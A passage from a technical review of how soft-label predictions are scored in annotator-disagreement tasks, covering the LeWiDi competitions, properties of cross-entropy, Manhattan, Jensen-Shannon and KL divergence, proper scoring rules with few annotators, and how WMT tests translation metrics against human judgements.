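To see whether the choice of metric matters in practice, Rizzi and colleagues recalculated the results of the 2023 Learning With Disagreements competition, or LeWiDi. The first edition, in 2021, had scored systems with cross-entropy against the soft labels and F1 against the hard ones. As Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, explain, the second edition made cross-entropy the main metric and reported F1 only as extra information. It had four datasets with two labels each:

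- HS-Brexit, 1,120 tweets that six people judged for hate speech.
- ArMIS, 943 Arabic tweets that three people judged for sexism.
- ConvAbuse, 4,050 conversations with chatbots, judged for abuse.
- MD-Agreement, 10,753 tweets judged for offensiveness.

Thirty teams submitted predictions. Rizzi and colleagues ranked them under each metric and averaged the changes over the four datasets:

| Metrics compared | Teams whose rank changed | Mean change in places |
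|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Manhattan | 79% | 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy and Euclidean | 73% | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon | 75% | 2.0 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 |
| Manhattan and Jensen-Shannon | 21% | 0.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon and Euclidean | 23% | 0.4 |

The 79% makes the difference sound larger than it is. If one team out of 25 falls from 5th place to 20th, the fifteen teams below it each move up one place. That changes the rank of 64% of the teams, but the mean change is only 1.2 places. The table also can't show which ranking is better. It is evidence that cross-entropy behaves differently from the other three metrics, but someone who prefers cross-entropy could read it as evidence against the other three.

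The official ArMIS results show how cross-entropy behaves when systems are overconfident. The best score was 0.469 and the worst was 11.595, from the team babysong. A baseline that always predicted the more common class scored better than babysong, with 8.908, although babysong's F1 was much higher (59 against 42). A system that answered 50% to every tweet would have scored 0.693 whatever the annotators said, because the natural logarithm of a half is −0.693. That would have beaten five of the 23 teams.

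The metrics may agree more when no system makes extreme predictions. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* compares three language models trained on vote shares. Every soft metric in the study, including Manhattan distance and cross-entropy, ranked them in the same order. One of the three never gave a probability below 0.07 or above 0.62, so it made few confident errors that cross-entropy would penalize heavily.

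### What changed in 2025

The LeWiDi organizers had seen some of these problems before the checklist appeared. In their 2023 overview, Leonardelli and colleagues point out that cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the annotators' votes, so scores on a divisive dataset are higher even for good systems. In 2025 they dropped it. Their overview, in which Leonardelli and colleagues cite the checklist as the reason, describes four datasets with different kinds of label:

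| Dataset | Labels | Soft metric |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Ironic or not | Manhattan |
| VariErr NLI | Any combination of entailment, neutral and contradiction | Manhattan, averaged over the three labels |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Ratings from 1 to 6 | Wasserstein |
| Paraphrase | Ratings from −5 to 5 | Wasserstein |

In VariErr NLI, annotators judge whether one statement follows from another and can choose several labels for the same pair, so each label gets its own yes-or-no distribution. In one item, half the annotators chose entailment, half chose neutral and nobody chose contradiction. A system that predicted 70%, 30% and 0% for these labels would have Manhattan distances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.27. The competition therefore used Manhattan distance only on two-way distributions and avoided the multiclass problems in the checklist.

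The organizers also added a second task, predicting each annotator's answer, because a soft label doesn't show who gave which answer. In HS-Brexit, for example, three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants and the other three were not. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others didn't. The metric here for irony and entailment was the share of annotators' answers that a system got wrong. For ratings, it was the average absolute error divided by the range of the scale.

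The same team could look good on one task and poor on the other. On the irony data, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* beat a simple baseline at predicting vote shares, with a Manhattan distance of 0.466 against 0.518, but did worse than the baseline at predicting individual answers, with an error rate of 0.414 against 0.316.

Leonardelli and colleagues call the new distances intuitive and robust. They base this on how the metrics work rather than on an experiment. For example, Wasserstein distance gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. They acknowledge that Wasserstein scores can't be compared across datasets, because the worst possible score depends on the length of the scale. For example, the winning team scored 0.746 on sarcasm and 1.200 on paraphrases, where lower is better. Dividing these scores by the largest possible distances, 5 and 10, gives 0.149 and 0.120, which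 reverses the order.

Five of the checklist's eight authors helped organize the 2025 competition, so its adoption there isn't independent confirmation. Xu and Jurgens also repeat the verdict on cross-entropy in their survey. Other researchers still use a mixture of metrics. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) takes Manhattan distance from the checklist but reports it alongside cross-entropy and a soft version of the Brier score. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) keeps cross-entropy as its main measure of how well image classifiers match human label shares.

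### No metric can pass the whole list

Rizzi and colleagues didn't publish the checks in the rest of this section, which apply simple arithmetic to their definitions and results.

Manhattan distance fails transitivity as the paper defines it. Suppose the target is a 0.9 probability of "yes", and two predictions give 1.0 and 0.7. The first is 0.2 from the target and the second is 0.4. Transitivity requires the two predictions to be less than 0.4 apart, but they are 0.6 apart because they lie on opposite sides of the target. Euclidean distance fails in the same way, with corresponding distances of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Rizzi and colleagues use the same three distributions, with the two predictions exchanged, to show that cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence fail.

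The problem can't be fixed with a better metric, because transitivity contradicts symmetry and fair penalization taken together. Write M(a, b) for the score of prediction b against target a, where both are probabilities of "yes" and lower is better:

1. Fair penalization with a target of 0.9 requires M(0.9, 1.0) < M(0.9, 0.7).
2. Transitivity then requires M(1.0, 0.7) < M(0.9, 0.7).
3. Fair penalization with a target of 0.7 requires M(0.7, 0.9) < M(0.7, 1.0).
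4. By symmetry, that is the same as M(0.9, 0.7) < M(1.0, 0.7), which contradicts step 2.

In its ordinary sense, transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Every metric that gives each system a single number has this property, so transitivity can't distinguish between the four candidates, and dropping it from the list doesn't affect the comparison.

### Two versions of Jensen-Shannon

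The checklist defines the Jensen-Shannon divergence but uses its square root in the examples, perhaps because the routine in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the root.

The difference affects one of the verdicts. The table's "yes" for the triangle inequality is right for the square root of the divergence but wrong for the formula in the paper. For the distributions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with base-2 logarithms, the divergence between the first and last is 1 bit. The divergence between each of them and the middle one is 0.31, which adds up to only 0.62, so the triangle inequality fails. The square roots of those two smaller divergences are 0.56 each and add up to 1.12, which is more than the direct distance of 1. The square root satisfies the inequality for all distributions, as the documentation for *SqrtJensenShannonDivergenceDistance* in the data-mining toolkit ELKI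 also notes.

Taking the square root never changes which of two predictions is better on a single item, but it can change which system is better on average. Suppose one system has divergences of 0 and 0.10 on two items and another has 0.04 on both. The second system does better on average, 0.04 against 0.05. After taking roots, the first does better, 0.16 against 0.20, because the root gives large errors less weight. Papers should therefore specify which version they use, especially since both are abbreviated JSD. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people and models judge text and images, specifies the Jensen-Shannon distance. Its other soft metric, total variation distance, is half the Manhattan distance.

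### Cross-entropy's zeros and perfect scores

Cross-entropy passes the boundedness test only because programmers replace a predicted probability of zero with a small constant. Rizzi and colleagues mention this and say that how it is done strongly affects the range of scores. Their score of 8.29 in the triangle example comes from a constant of 10⁻¹², and a constant of 10⁻⁶ would give 4.14.

The constant can also change which prediction wins. For the comment that nine out of ten people found offensive, a prediction of (0.2, 0.8) gets the majority wrong and scores 1.47 with a constant of either 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁶. The certain "yes" scores 2.76 with 10⁻¹², which is worse, and 1.38 with 10⁻⁶, which is better. A competition that uses cross-entropy should therefore publish its constant or require every predicted probability to be above some minimum.

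The complaint that perfect predictions get unequal cross-entropy scores is less serious. Those scores, 0.69 and 0.33, are the entropies of the two targets. They are the same for every system, so they can't change a ranking. They matter only when someone compares scores between datasets, and KL divergence removes that source of unfairness by subtracting the entropy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses this relationship to train its models with cross-entropy and report KL divergence.

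Rizzi and colleagues also blame entropy for cross-entropy's failure on fair penalization. That can't be right, because both predictions in their example have the same target, so entropy adds the same amount to both scores.

### The 2% that should be zero

With two labels, the errors on "yes" and "no" are always the same size. If that size is d, Manhattan distance is d + d = 2d, and Euclidean distance is √(d² + d²) ≈ 1.41d. Manhattan distance is therefore always √2 times Euclidean distance, both on each item and on average over a test set. The two metrics must rank systems identically, yet 2% of the teams changed places.

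The most likely source is the ranking procedure. Rizzi and colleagues compared teams from top to bottom with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each pair of systems, this test orders the item-by-item score differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favor one system. In their 2025 overview, Leonardelli and colleagues describe how they used it to group tied systems. Each system joins the current group unless it differs significantly from the group's best system, in which case it starts a new group. On the paraphrase data, three teams with scores of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200 shared first place.

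Multiplying every score by 1.41 shouldn't affect this test either, since it doesn't change the order of the differences or their signs. But with only a few annotators per item, many differences are exactly equal, and a computer's rounding of square roots can make them slightly unequal. This may push a borderline result across the significance threshold and split a group. Alternatively, some teams may have submitted probabilities that didn't add up to one, in which case the two distances are no longer proportional.

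Another inconsistency in the published figures is harder to explain. The share of teams whose rank differs is 79% between cross-entropy and Manhattan distance, 73% between cross-entropy and Euclidean distance, and 2% between Euclidean and Manhattan distance. Any team counted in the first share must also be counted in at least one of the other two, so the first can't exceed 75%. Either one of these figures is wrong or the comparisons didn't cover the same teams. This doesn't undermine the broad finding that cross-entropy ranks teams differently from the two distance metrics, but the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on much.

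### Two properties that changed their meaning

*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) used sum invariance and scale sensitivity earlier, applying them to the values of outcomes rather than their probabilities. On a sarcasm scale, for example, one would add 1 to every rating, or halve every rating, and compare the distance between two distributions before and after the change. Halving the ratings brings the outcomes closer together, so a scale-sensitive metric must give a smaller distance.

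Wasserstein distance has both properties in this original sense. Manhattan and Euclidean distance aren't scale-sensitive, because they ignore how far apart the ratings are.

Rizzi and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities. Halving (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.45, 0.05), which doesn't sum to one, so no group of annotators could produce it. SciPy's Jensen-Shannon routine rescales such inputs to sum to one, so halving both distributions leaves the score unchanged and the routine fails the test, although the metric's formula passes. Their version of scale sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of how a metric behaves on real predictions. The original version supports using Wasserstein distance for rating scales.

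The checklist leaves out Bellemare and colleagues' third property, which is that training a model on the metric still moves it toward the true distribution when only a sample of outcomes is available. KL divergence has this property, but Wasserstein distance does not.

### How much depends on fair penalization

The next table gives the property counts after these corrections. It keeps the checklist's definitions and replaces zero probabilities with a small constant. It also adds KL divergence and squared Euclidean distance, which is the soft Brier score in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*.

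| Metric | Published count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, Euclidean | 9 | 8 |
| Squared Euclidean | not tested | 7 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (the root) | not tested separately | 6 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 6 | 5 |
| KL divergence | not tested | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | 2 | 2 |

KL divergence satisfies twice as many properties as cross-entropy, although the two always rank systems in the same order. Counting the properties each metric satisfies is therefore a poor way to tell which one will identify the right system.

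Fair penalization matters far more than the other properties because it determines how a metric orders predictions. With two labels, it requires every metric to order the predictions for an item by the size of their error, as Manhattan distance does. This rules out cross-entropy. It also makes the requirement of a minimum at a perfect match redundant, since a perfect match has the smallest possible error. Someone who mainly wants warning of rare answers has no reason to accept fair penalization.

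People who accept fair penalization still have to decide how errors should add up over a test set. Suppose one system's predicted shares are off by 0 and 0.4 on two items, and another's are off by 0.25 on both. The first system does better under Manhattan distance because its average error is smaller (0.20 against 0.25). Under squared Euclidean distance, the second does better because squaring gives the single large error more weight. Both metrics satisfy fair penalization, and in the corrected count they differ only in whether they satisfy the triangle inequality.

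The triangle inequality has a practical use here, since soft labels often come from only a handful of people. If one of five annotators had answered differently, the target would have moved by a Manhattan distance of 0.4, so no prediction's Manhattan score could have changed by more than 0.4. Cross-entropy scores can change much more. With a constant of 10⁻¹², a prediction of (1, 0) scores 0 when all five annotators say yes, but 5.5 when one of them says no.

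None of the nine properties covers whether a model is more uncertain about items that annotators disagreed on. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* measures this by correlating the entropy of each prediction with the entropy of the votes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* uses a similar correlation and also reports the difference between a model's average prediction on items where everyone said yes and its average on items where everyone said no. A model that answers 0.5 to everything gets a difference of zero, even if its Manhattan distance on the contested items is good.

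## Does a metric reward the true distribution when few people labelled each item?

A soft label from five people is a rough estimate of how all readers would label an item. Suppose 90% of readers would call a comment offensive, and a researcher asks five of them at random. All five say yes 59% of the time, four say yes 33% of the time, and three or fewer say yes the remaining 8% of the time. The soft label can never be 0.9, because five votes only allow multiples of 0.2. A system that predicts 0.9 should still get the best score on average, and it does under cross-entropy and the Brier score. But a system that predicts 1.0 does better under Manhattan distance, which the property checklist favored and the LeWiDi competition adopted.

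Samples of this size are normal. The four datasets in the 2023 competition have between two and seven annotators per item, according to *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*. ChaosNLI, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), is one of the few datasets with far more. It has 100 labels per item for natural language inference, the same task as in VariErr NLI. For its items from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label. With 100 annotators, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026, *Human-Residual Steering*). These rates are high partly because the original votes were close.

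### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecast q a penalty S(q, y) once somebody's answer y is known. If the answers follow the true distribution p, the expected penalty is

S(q, p) = Σ p(y) S(q, y)

The rule is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every forecast q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these terms for rewards instead of penalties, so its inequality is reversed. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If 60% of people would say yes, forecasts of 60% and 100% get the same expected accuracy.

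Gneiting and Raftery also prove which rules are proper. With two possible answers, the proof can be drawn by plotting an honest forecaster's expected reward as a curve against p, the true probability of "yes". The expected reward of someone who always reports the same q is a straight line on this plot, because it is a weighted average of two fixed rewards. Honest reporting is optimal if every such line touches the curve at q and never rises above it, which happens when the curve is convex. The gap between the curve and the line is the expected reward lost by reporting q when the truth is p. For the Brier score, the gap is the squared Euclidean distance between p and q, and for the logarithmic score it is KL divergence.

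Both scores also work with soft labels. Cross-entropy averages over the votes, and every vote comes from p, so its expected value is the same whether the researcher asks one person or a thousand, and it is lowest at q = p. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, use this equality to train image classifiers. On each pass through the data, they train the model on one randomly drawn vote per image instead of the whole distribution of votes. When they drew from the full set of about 50 votes per image, the final cross-entropy was 0.505, compared with 0.510 for ordinary soft-label training, which isn't a significant difference.

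Manhattan distance has no such guarantee. When only one person labels an item, it equals 2(1 − q(y)), where q(y) is the probability the system gave to that person's answer. Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding reward the linear score and show that it is improper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcome. If 60% of people would say yes and one person chosen at random labels the item, predicting the true probability of 0.6 has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.96, while predicting 1.0 has a lower expected distance of 0.80.

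### Five annotators and a true share of 90%

The next table gives the expected scores for the comment at the start, with five annotators. Lower is better. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the prediction and the soft label, summed over both answers, and 10⁻¹² replaces any predicted probability of zero.

| Metric | Predict 0.7 | Predict 0.9 (the truth) | Predict 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
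| Manhattan distance | 0.440 | 0.236 | 0.200 |
| Brier score | 0.116 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.441 | 0.325 | 2.763 |
| KL divergence | 0.223 | 0.106 | 2.544 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (the root) | 0.236 | 0.166 | 0.124 |

The expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the sampled share. Here the median is 1.0, because the chance that all five people say yes is more than half. The expected squared error is lowest at the mean, which is the true share however many people vote. With two labels, Euclidean distance without the square is proportional to Manhattan distance, so it has the same flaw of rewarding the median instead of the true share.

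With five annotators, the best prediction under Manhattan distance is 60% for any true share between 50% and 69%, 80% for shares between 69% and 87%, and 100% above that. A system that rounded its predictions this way would score better than one that predicted the exact shares.

Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks the three predictions correctly, but it isn't proper either. Its expected value is lowest for a prediction of about 94%, where it is 0.028. Its square root is much worse, and ranks a prediction of 100% well ahead of the true distribution.

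A larger test set makes the wrong ranking more certain, because it reduces the noise in the average. On each item with a 90% share, the system that predicts 1.0 beats the system that predicts 0.9 by 0.2 when the vote is unanimous, and loses by 0.2 otherwise. The overconfident system gets the better average about 96% of the time over 100 such items, and practically always over 1,000.

The strength of the pull toward the majority depends on how many people voted, not on how often annotators make mistakes. This makes it a poor way to correct for mistakes, even if a lone dissenting vote is often one. Someone who knows the error rate can correct the soft labels for it directly.

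A better defense of Manhattan distance is that the aim may be to predict how the panel itself will split. In ArMIS and HS-Brexit, the same few people judged every tweet. If the aim is to predict their votes, those votes are the whole target rather than a sample of wider opinion. Manhattan distance then rewards predicting the median of the splits that the system considers possible, and the Brier score rewards predicting the mean. Either is reasonable, but the results describe only those few people, not the public.

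### An exact property for soft labels

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, define the property that soft labels need. They wanted to compare the distribution of temperatures that a climate model produces with a limited number of observations, which is the same problem with weather in place of annotators. They call a metric d "k-proper" if, for observations s made up of k independent draws from p,

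E[d(p, s)] ≤ E[d(q, s)] for every prediction q

They prove that a metric derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k. Such a metric is the average score over the k observations minus a term that depends only on the observations. That term is the same for every system, and the expected average score is lowest when a system predicts the true distribution p. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, as long as each one follows p.

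KL divergence and the squared Euclidean distance therefore reward the true distribution for any number of annotators k. Wasserstein distance, which LeWiDi uses for rating scales, generally does so only in the limit as k grows. In one of Thorarinsdottir and colleagues' examples, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is a single observation. The true distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1/3, while a forecast that puts all its probability on the midpoint gets a better score of 1/4. In simulations with more observations, a forecast made of a few evenly spaced points still scored better than the true distribution up to k = 25.

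The same thing happens on a sarcasm scale. Suppose 80% of readers would rate a reply 1, 10% would rate it 2 and 10% would rate it 3, and three people rate it. The true distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.35, while a prediction that puts everything on rating 1 gets 0.30, and lower is better. Squaring the errors in the running totals before adding them up fixes this, giving 0.083 for the true distribution and 0.133 for the other prediction. The squared version gives the same rankings as the ranked probability score (RPS), a proper score for ordered categories. It still gives partial credit for near misses, so competition organisers can use it to account for the size of an error without this bias.

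### What the property does to the checklist

Counting propriety as a tenth property changes little. In the corrected count, Manhattan distance stays at eight, squared Euclidean distance rises from seven to eight, and cross-entropy rises from two to three. Requiring propriety reverses the recommendation. It rules out Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and both versions of Jensen-Shannon, and leaves cross-entropy, KL divergence and squared Euclidean distance.

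The requirement also conflicts with having both symmetry and the triangle inequality, two properties already on the list. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's 1971 result that, with two labels, a symmetric metric can come from a proper scoring rule only if it is a multiple of the squared difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The squared difference violates the triangle inequality, since it is 1 between 0 and 1 but only 0.25 from 0 to 0.5 and 0.25 from 0.5 to 1, which add up to 0.5. So no metric derived from a proper scoring rule can be symmetric and also satisfy the triangle inequality, and researchers have to choose between a score that behaves like a distance and one that rewards the true distribution.

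For two labels, squared Euclidean distance is a good compromise. It is k-proper, satisfies fair penalization, and stays finite when a system predicts a probability of zero.

### How fast the problem shrinks

The obvious remedy is to ask more people, so the next table varies the number of annotators and keeps the true share at 90%. Predicting 1.0 has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.200 however many annotators there are. The last column gives the largest possible gap, across all true shares, between the true share and the prediction with the lowest expected Manhattan distance.

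| Annotators | Expected Manhattan distance of the truth | Best prediction | Largest gap for any true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 1.0 | 50 points |
| 3 | 0.292 | 1.0 | 21 points |
| 5 | 0.236 | 1.0 | 13 points |
| 7 | 0.191 | 0.857 | 9 points |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.9 | 7 points |
| 20 | 0.103 | 0.9 | 3 points |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.9 | 0.7 points |

The largest gap roughly halves when the number of annotators doubles. With 20 annotators it is smaller than most meaningful differences between systems, and with 100 it is negligible. With the three to six annotators per item of a typical dataset, the gap still matters, especially when the best systems are close together. A system that is far off still scores badly with five annotators, as the 0.440 for a prediction of 0.7 shows. Under the Brier score, by contrast, the true distribution scores 0.02 better than a prediction of 1.0 at every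 sample size.

Sampling also affects proper metrics, but it adds the same expected amount to every system's score, so rankings within a dataset are preserved on average. With five annotators, even a perfect prediction of 0.9 gets an average KL divergence of 0.106. Scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators are not comparable, because the added amount depends on that number.

An experiment on ChaosNLI fits this well. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared models trained on soft labels with models trained by label smoothing, which adds the same amount of uncertainty to every majority label. Against all 100 annotators, soft-label training had a KL divergence of 0.136, and the better of two smoothing settings had 0.177. Kohli then set aside 20 annotators for scoring and trained on the other 80. The scores became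 0.171 and 0.212, so both rose by 0.035 and the gap stayed the same. (A standard approximation for three labels predicts a rise of 0.04.)

### How many annotators each metric needs

In the main experiment, Kohli tested how many annotators a training set needs. Kohli trained a language model on soft labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item, with five random starting points and five random subsets of annotators, and scored it on 467 other items. The metrics were KL divergence and entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is more uncertain on the items that people disagreed about. The percentages are shares of the improvement gained by going from majority labels to soft labels from all 100 annotators.

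| Annotators per training item | KL divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Ten annotators are nearly enough for KL divergence, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the less popular labels, which a small sample often misses. The pattern also appeared on DICES-990, a dataset of conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, where three annotators gave 90% of the improvement on KL divergence and 62% on entropy correlation.

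Label smoothing lowered KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at its best setting, but it never raised entropy correlation above 0.489. That correlation was 0.487 without smoothing and 0.643 with soft labels. A model can get closer to the votes on average by being less confident on every item, without learning which items people disagree on.

The test labels in the main experiment always came from all 100 annotators, so the table doesn't show how many annotators a test set needs. Kohli also reports that the entropy of a soft label from three annotators has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of the label from all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.85 for twenty. A model that predicted the 100-person distributions perfectly would therefore get an entropy correlation of 0.44 on a test set with three annotators per item. Anyone who reports this metric on a small panel should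 also report this maximum, or at least the number of annotators.

When more annotators are too expensive, adding a fraction of a vote to each label's count before computing the shares can help. With ten annotators and a third of a vote added to each of the three labels, Kohli's model reached a KL divergence of 0.137, almost the same as with 100 annotators. The added votes had no significant effect on entropy correlation.

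### When two metrics disagree about an improvement

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the choice between a proper and an improper score affects a conclusion. Their method adjusts the internal activations of a language model that rates texts, so that its predicted ratings match the spread of human ones. They compared training on RPS with training on cross-entropy on eleven benchmarks with ordered ratings, most with three raters per item. The average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.370 with RPS training and 0.389 with cross-entropy, and RPS training did better on all eleven benchmarks. When they instead used RPS to score the predictions against individual ratings, the average gain from RPS training was only 0.002, and it did better on eight of the eleven.

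These two gains are in different units, so the direction of the change is more informative than their sizes. For overall quality in the dialogue dataset Topical-Chat, RPS training improved the Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.457 to 0.440 but worsened the proper score from 0.610 to 0.645, and both differences were significant. Jensen-Shannon distance rewards overconfidence on small panels, so part of the apparent gain may come from matching the uneven distributions that three votes produce. Lyu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they claim only that RPS training helps with matching distributions.

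The two metrics sometimes agree. Compared with the best method that only recalibrates the model's output, the full method lowered the average Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.377 to 0.352 (about 7%) and the average proper score from 0.495 to 0.466 (about 6%). That result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the improper metric.

### Does reverse KL divergence reward a collapsed prediction?

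KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* uses the usual form, KL(p‖q), and rejects the reverse, KL(q‖p). It argues that for a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reverse form is lowest at (1, 0, 0), which puts all the probability on the majority label.

A perfect match scores 0, the lowest possible value, in either direction of KL divergence, so the reverse form does not favour collapse to (1, 0, 0). That prediction has a reverse divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is worse than the 0.24 for predicting one third for each label. Reverse KL can lead to collapse when a model can't produce the target distribution and must approximate it with a simpler one, but a classifier can output any three probabilities. The reverse form does penalize collapse much less than the usual form, which gives (1, 0, 0) a score of 10.2 with a constant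 of 10⁻¹², and infinity without one.

A better reason to avoid the reverse form is that it isn't k-proper. When all five annotators say yes, the soft label gives "no" a share of zero, and reverse KL divergence heavily penalizes any system that gave "no" any probability. For the comment with a true share of 90%, with 10⁻¹² in place of zero shares, the true prediction has an expected score of 1.47, which is worse than the 0.12 for a prediction of 100%. (Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula for KL divergence with the prediction first, but their proof applies to the form with the observed shares first.) *Distributions In, Distributions Out* therefore uses the right direction, and with small panels the choice matters even more than the paper's argument suggests.

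## How is a metric tested against human judgements?

Machine translation researchers have been testing metrics against human judgements the longest. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics every year since 2007, and its organizers have several times changed the meta-metric, the statistic that compares each metric's scores with the human ones. Each change fixed a fault, but the newer meta-metrics have faults too, and two reasonable meta-metrics can still rank different metrics first.

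### The standard experiment

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the largest experiments of this kind, in which Microsoft collected 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 translation systems between 2018 and 2021. In each round, two to four systems translated the same sample of about 500 sentences. Bilingual raters scored every translation from 0 to 100 against the original text. The raters didn't see a human reference translation, so they couldn't favor systems that used the same words as the reference. Each system's human score was the average score of its translations.

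Twelve metrics then scored the systems. They included BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference, and COMET, a neural network trained on earlier human ratings.

Many recent WMT tests have professional translators mark errors instead of giving ratings. In this scheme, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a minor error usually subtracts one point and a major error subtracts five.

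A system-level test compares the average scores of whole systems, while an item-level test compares scores for single translations. Translation researchers call item-level tests "segment-level", where a segment is a sentence or a paragraph. A metric can do well on one test and badly on the other, because averaging over hundreds of items cancels random errors but leaves any consistent bias for or against a system. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the language model GPT-4.1, prompted to grade translations, shared first place at the system level but came 18th at the item level. YiSi-1, an older metric that measures similarity in meaning to a reference, came fourth at the system level and first at the item level. The system-level result is the one to use when choosing between two systems, and the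 item-level result is the one to use when software has to pick the best of several translations of one sentence.

### How one weak system can make a metric look good

Suppose people and a metric score four systems as follows:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 85 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.40 |

Pearson's correlation, which WMT adopted as its official system-level measure in 2014, shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Here it is 0.97, but without System 4 it falls to −0.78, because the metric gives its lowest score to the best of the remaining systems. The 0.97 therefore shows only that the metric can separate an obviously bad system from the rest.

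The same thing happened at WMT in 2019, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) show in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest. With them included, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97, almost as high as the neural metric ESIM's 0.99. Without them, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and ESIM's only to 0.93. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

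Mathur and colleagues use medians to look for outliers, because a very weak system distorts the mean and standard deviation normally used to find it. They take each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. If the result is above 2.5, they set the system aside. In the example, the median score is 84.5 and the median distance is 3, so System 4 gets 24.5 / (1.483 × 3), or 5.5. The usual method would miss it because it is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

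Removing outliers can also hide a metric's failures. On Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation with human judgements was −0.57 across all eleven systems and 0.82 without one outlier. Users need to know when a metric gives a high score to a terrible system, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

### Counting correct choices

Pairwise accuracy avoids giving extra weight to large differences. It is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do:

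PA = pairs in the same order / all pairs

The example has six pairs of systems. The metric orders System 1 incorrectly against Systems 2 and 3 but gets the other four pairs right, so its pairwise accuracy (PA) is 4/6, or 0.67. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau equals 2 × PA − 1, so the two measures differ only in scale.

Kocmi and colleagues argue for pairwise accuracy because people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. Also, a one-point difference on some metrics means different things in different languages, so a correlation across languages would mix incompatible scales. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of each difference, which is always comparable.

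Their results for three of the metrics, in percent, were:

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs that differ significantly (p < 0.05) | 1,176 pairs that differ at p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| chrF (overlap in characters) | 75.6 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

The second and third columns include only pairs whose human ratings differ by a statistically significant amount. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the accuracy on the other 1,627 pairs, which is about 70% for COMET and 60% for BLEU, compared with 50% for random guessing. Much of the disagreement between metrics and people therefore comes from pairs with no significant difference in human ratings.

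Pairwise accuracy reduces the effect of a weak system but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, the three pairs that include System 4 are easy, and without them the accuracy is only 1/3. A competition with many poor entries will therefore make every metric look better than it is.

### Giving credit for ties

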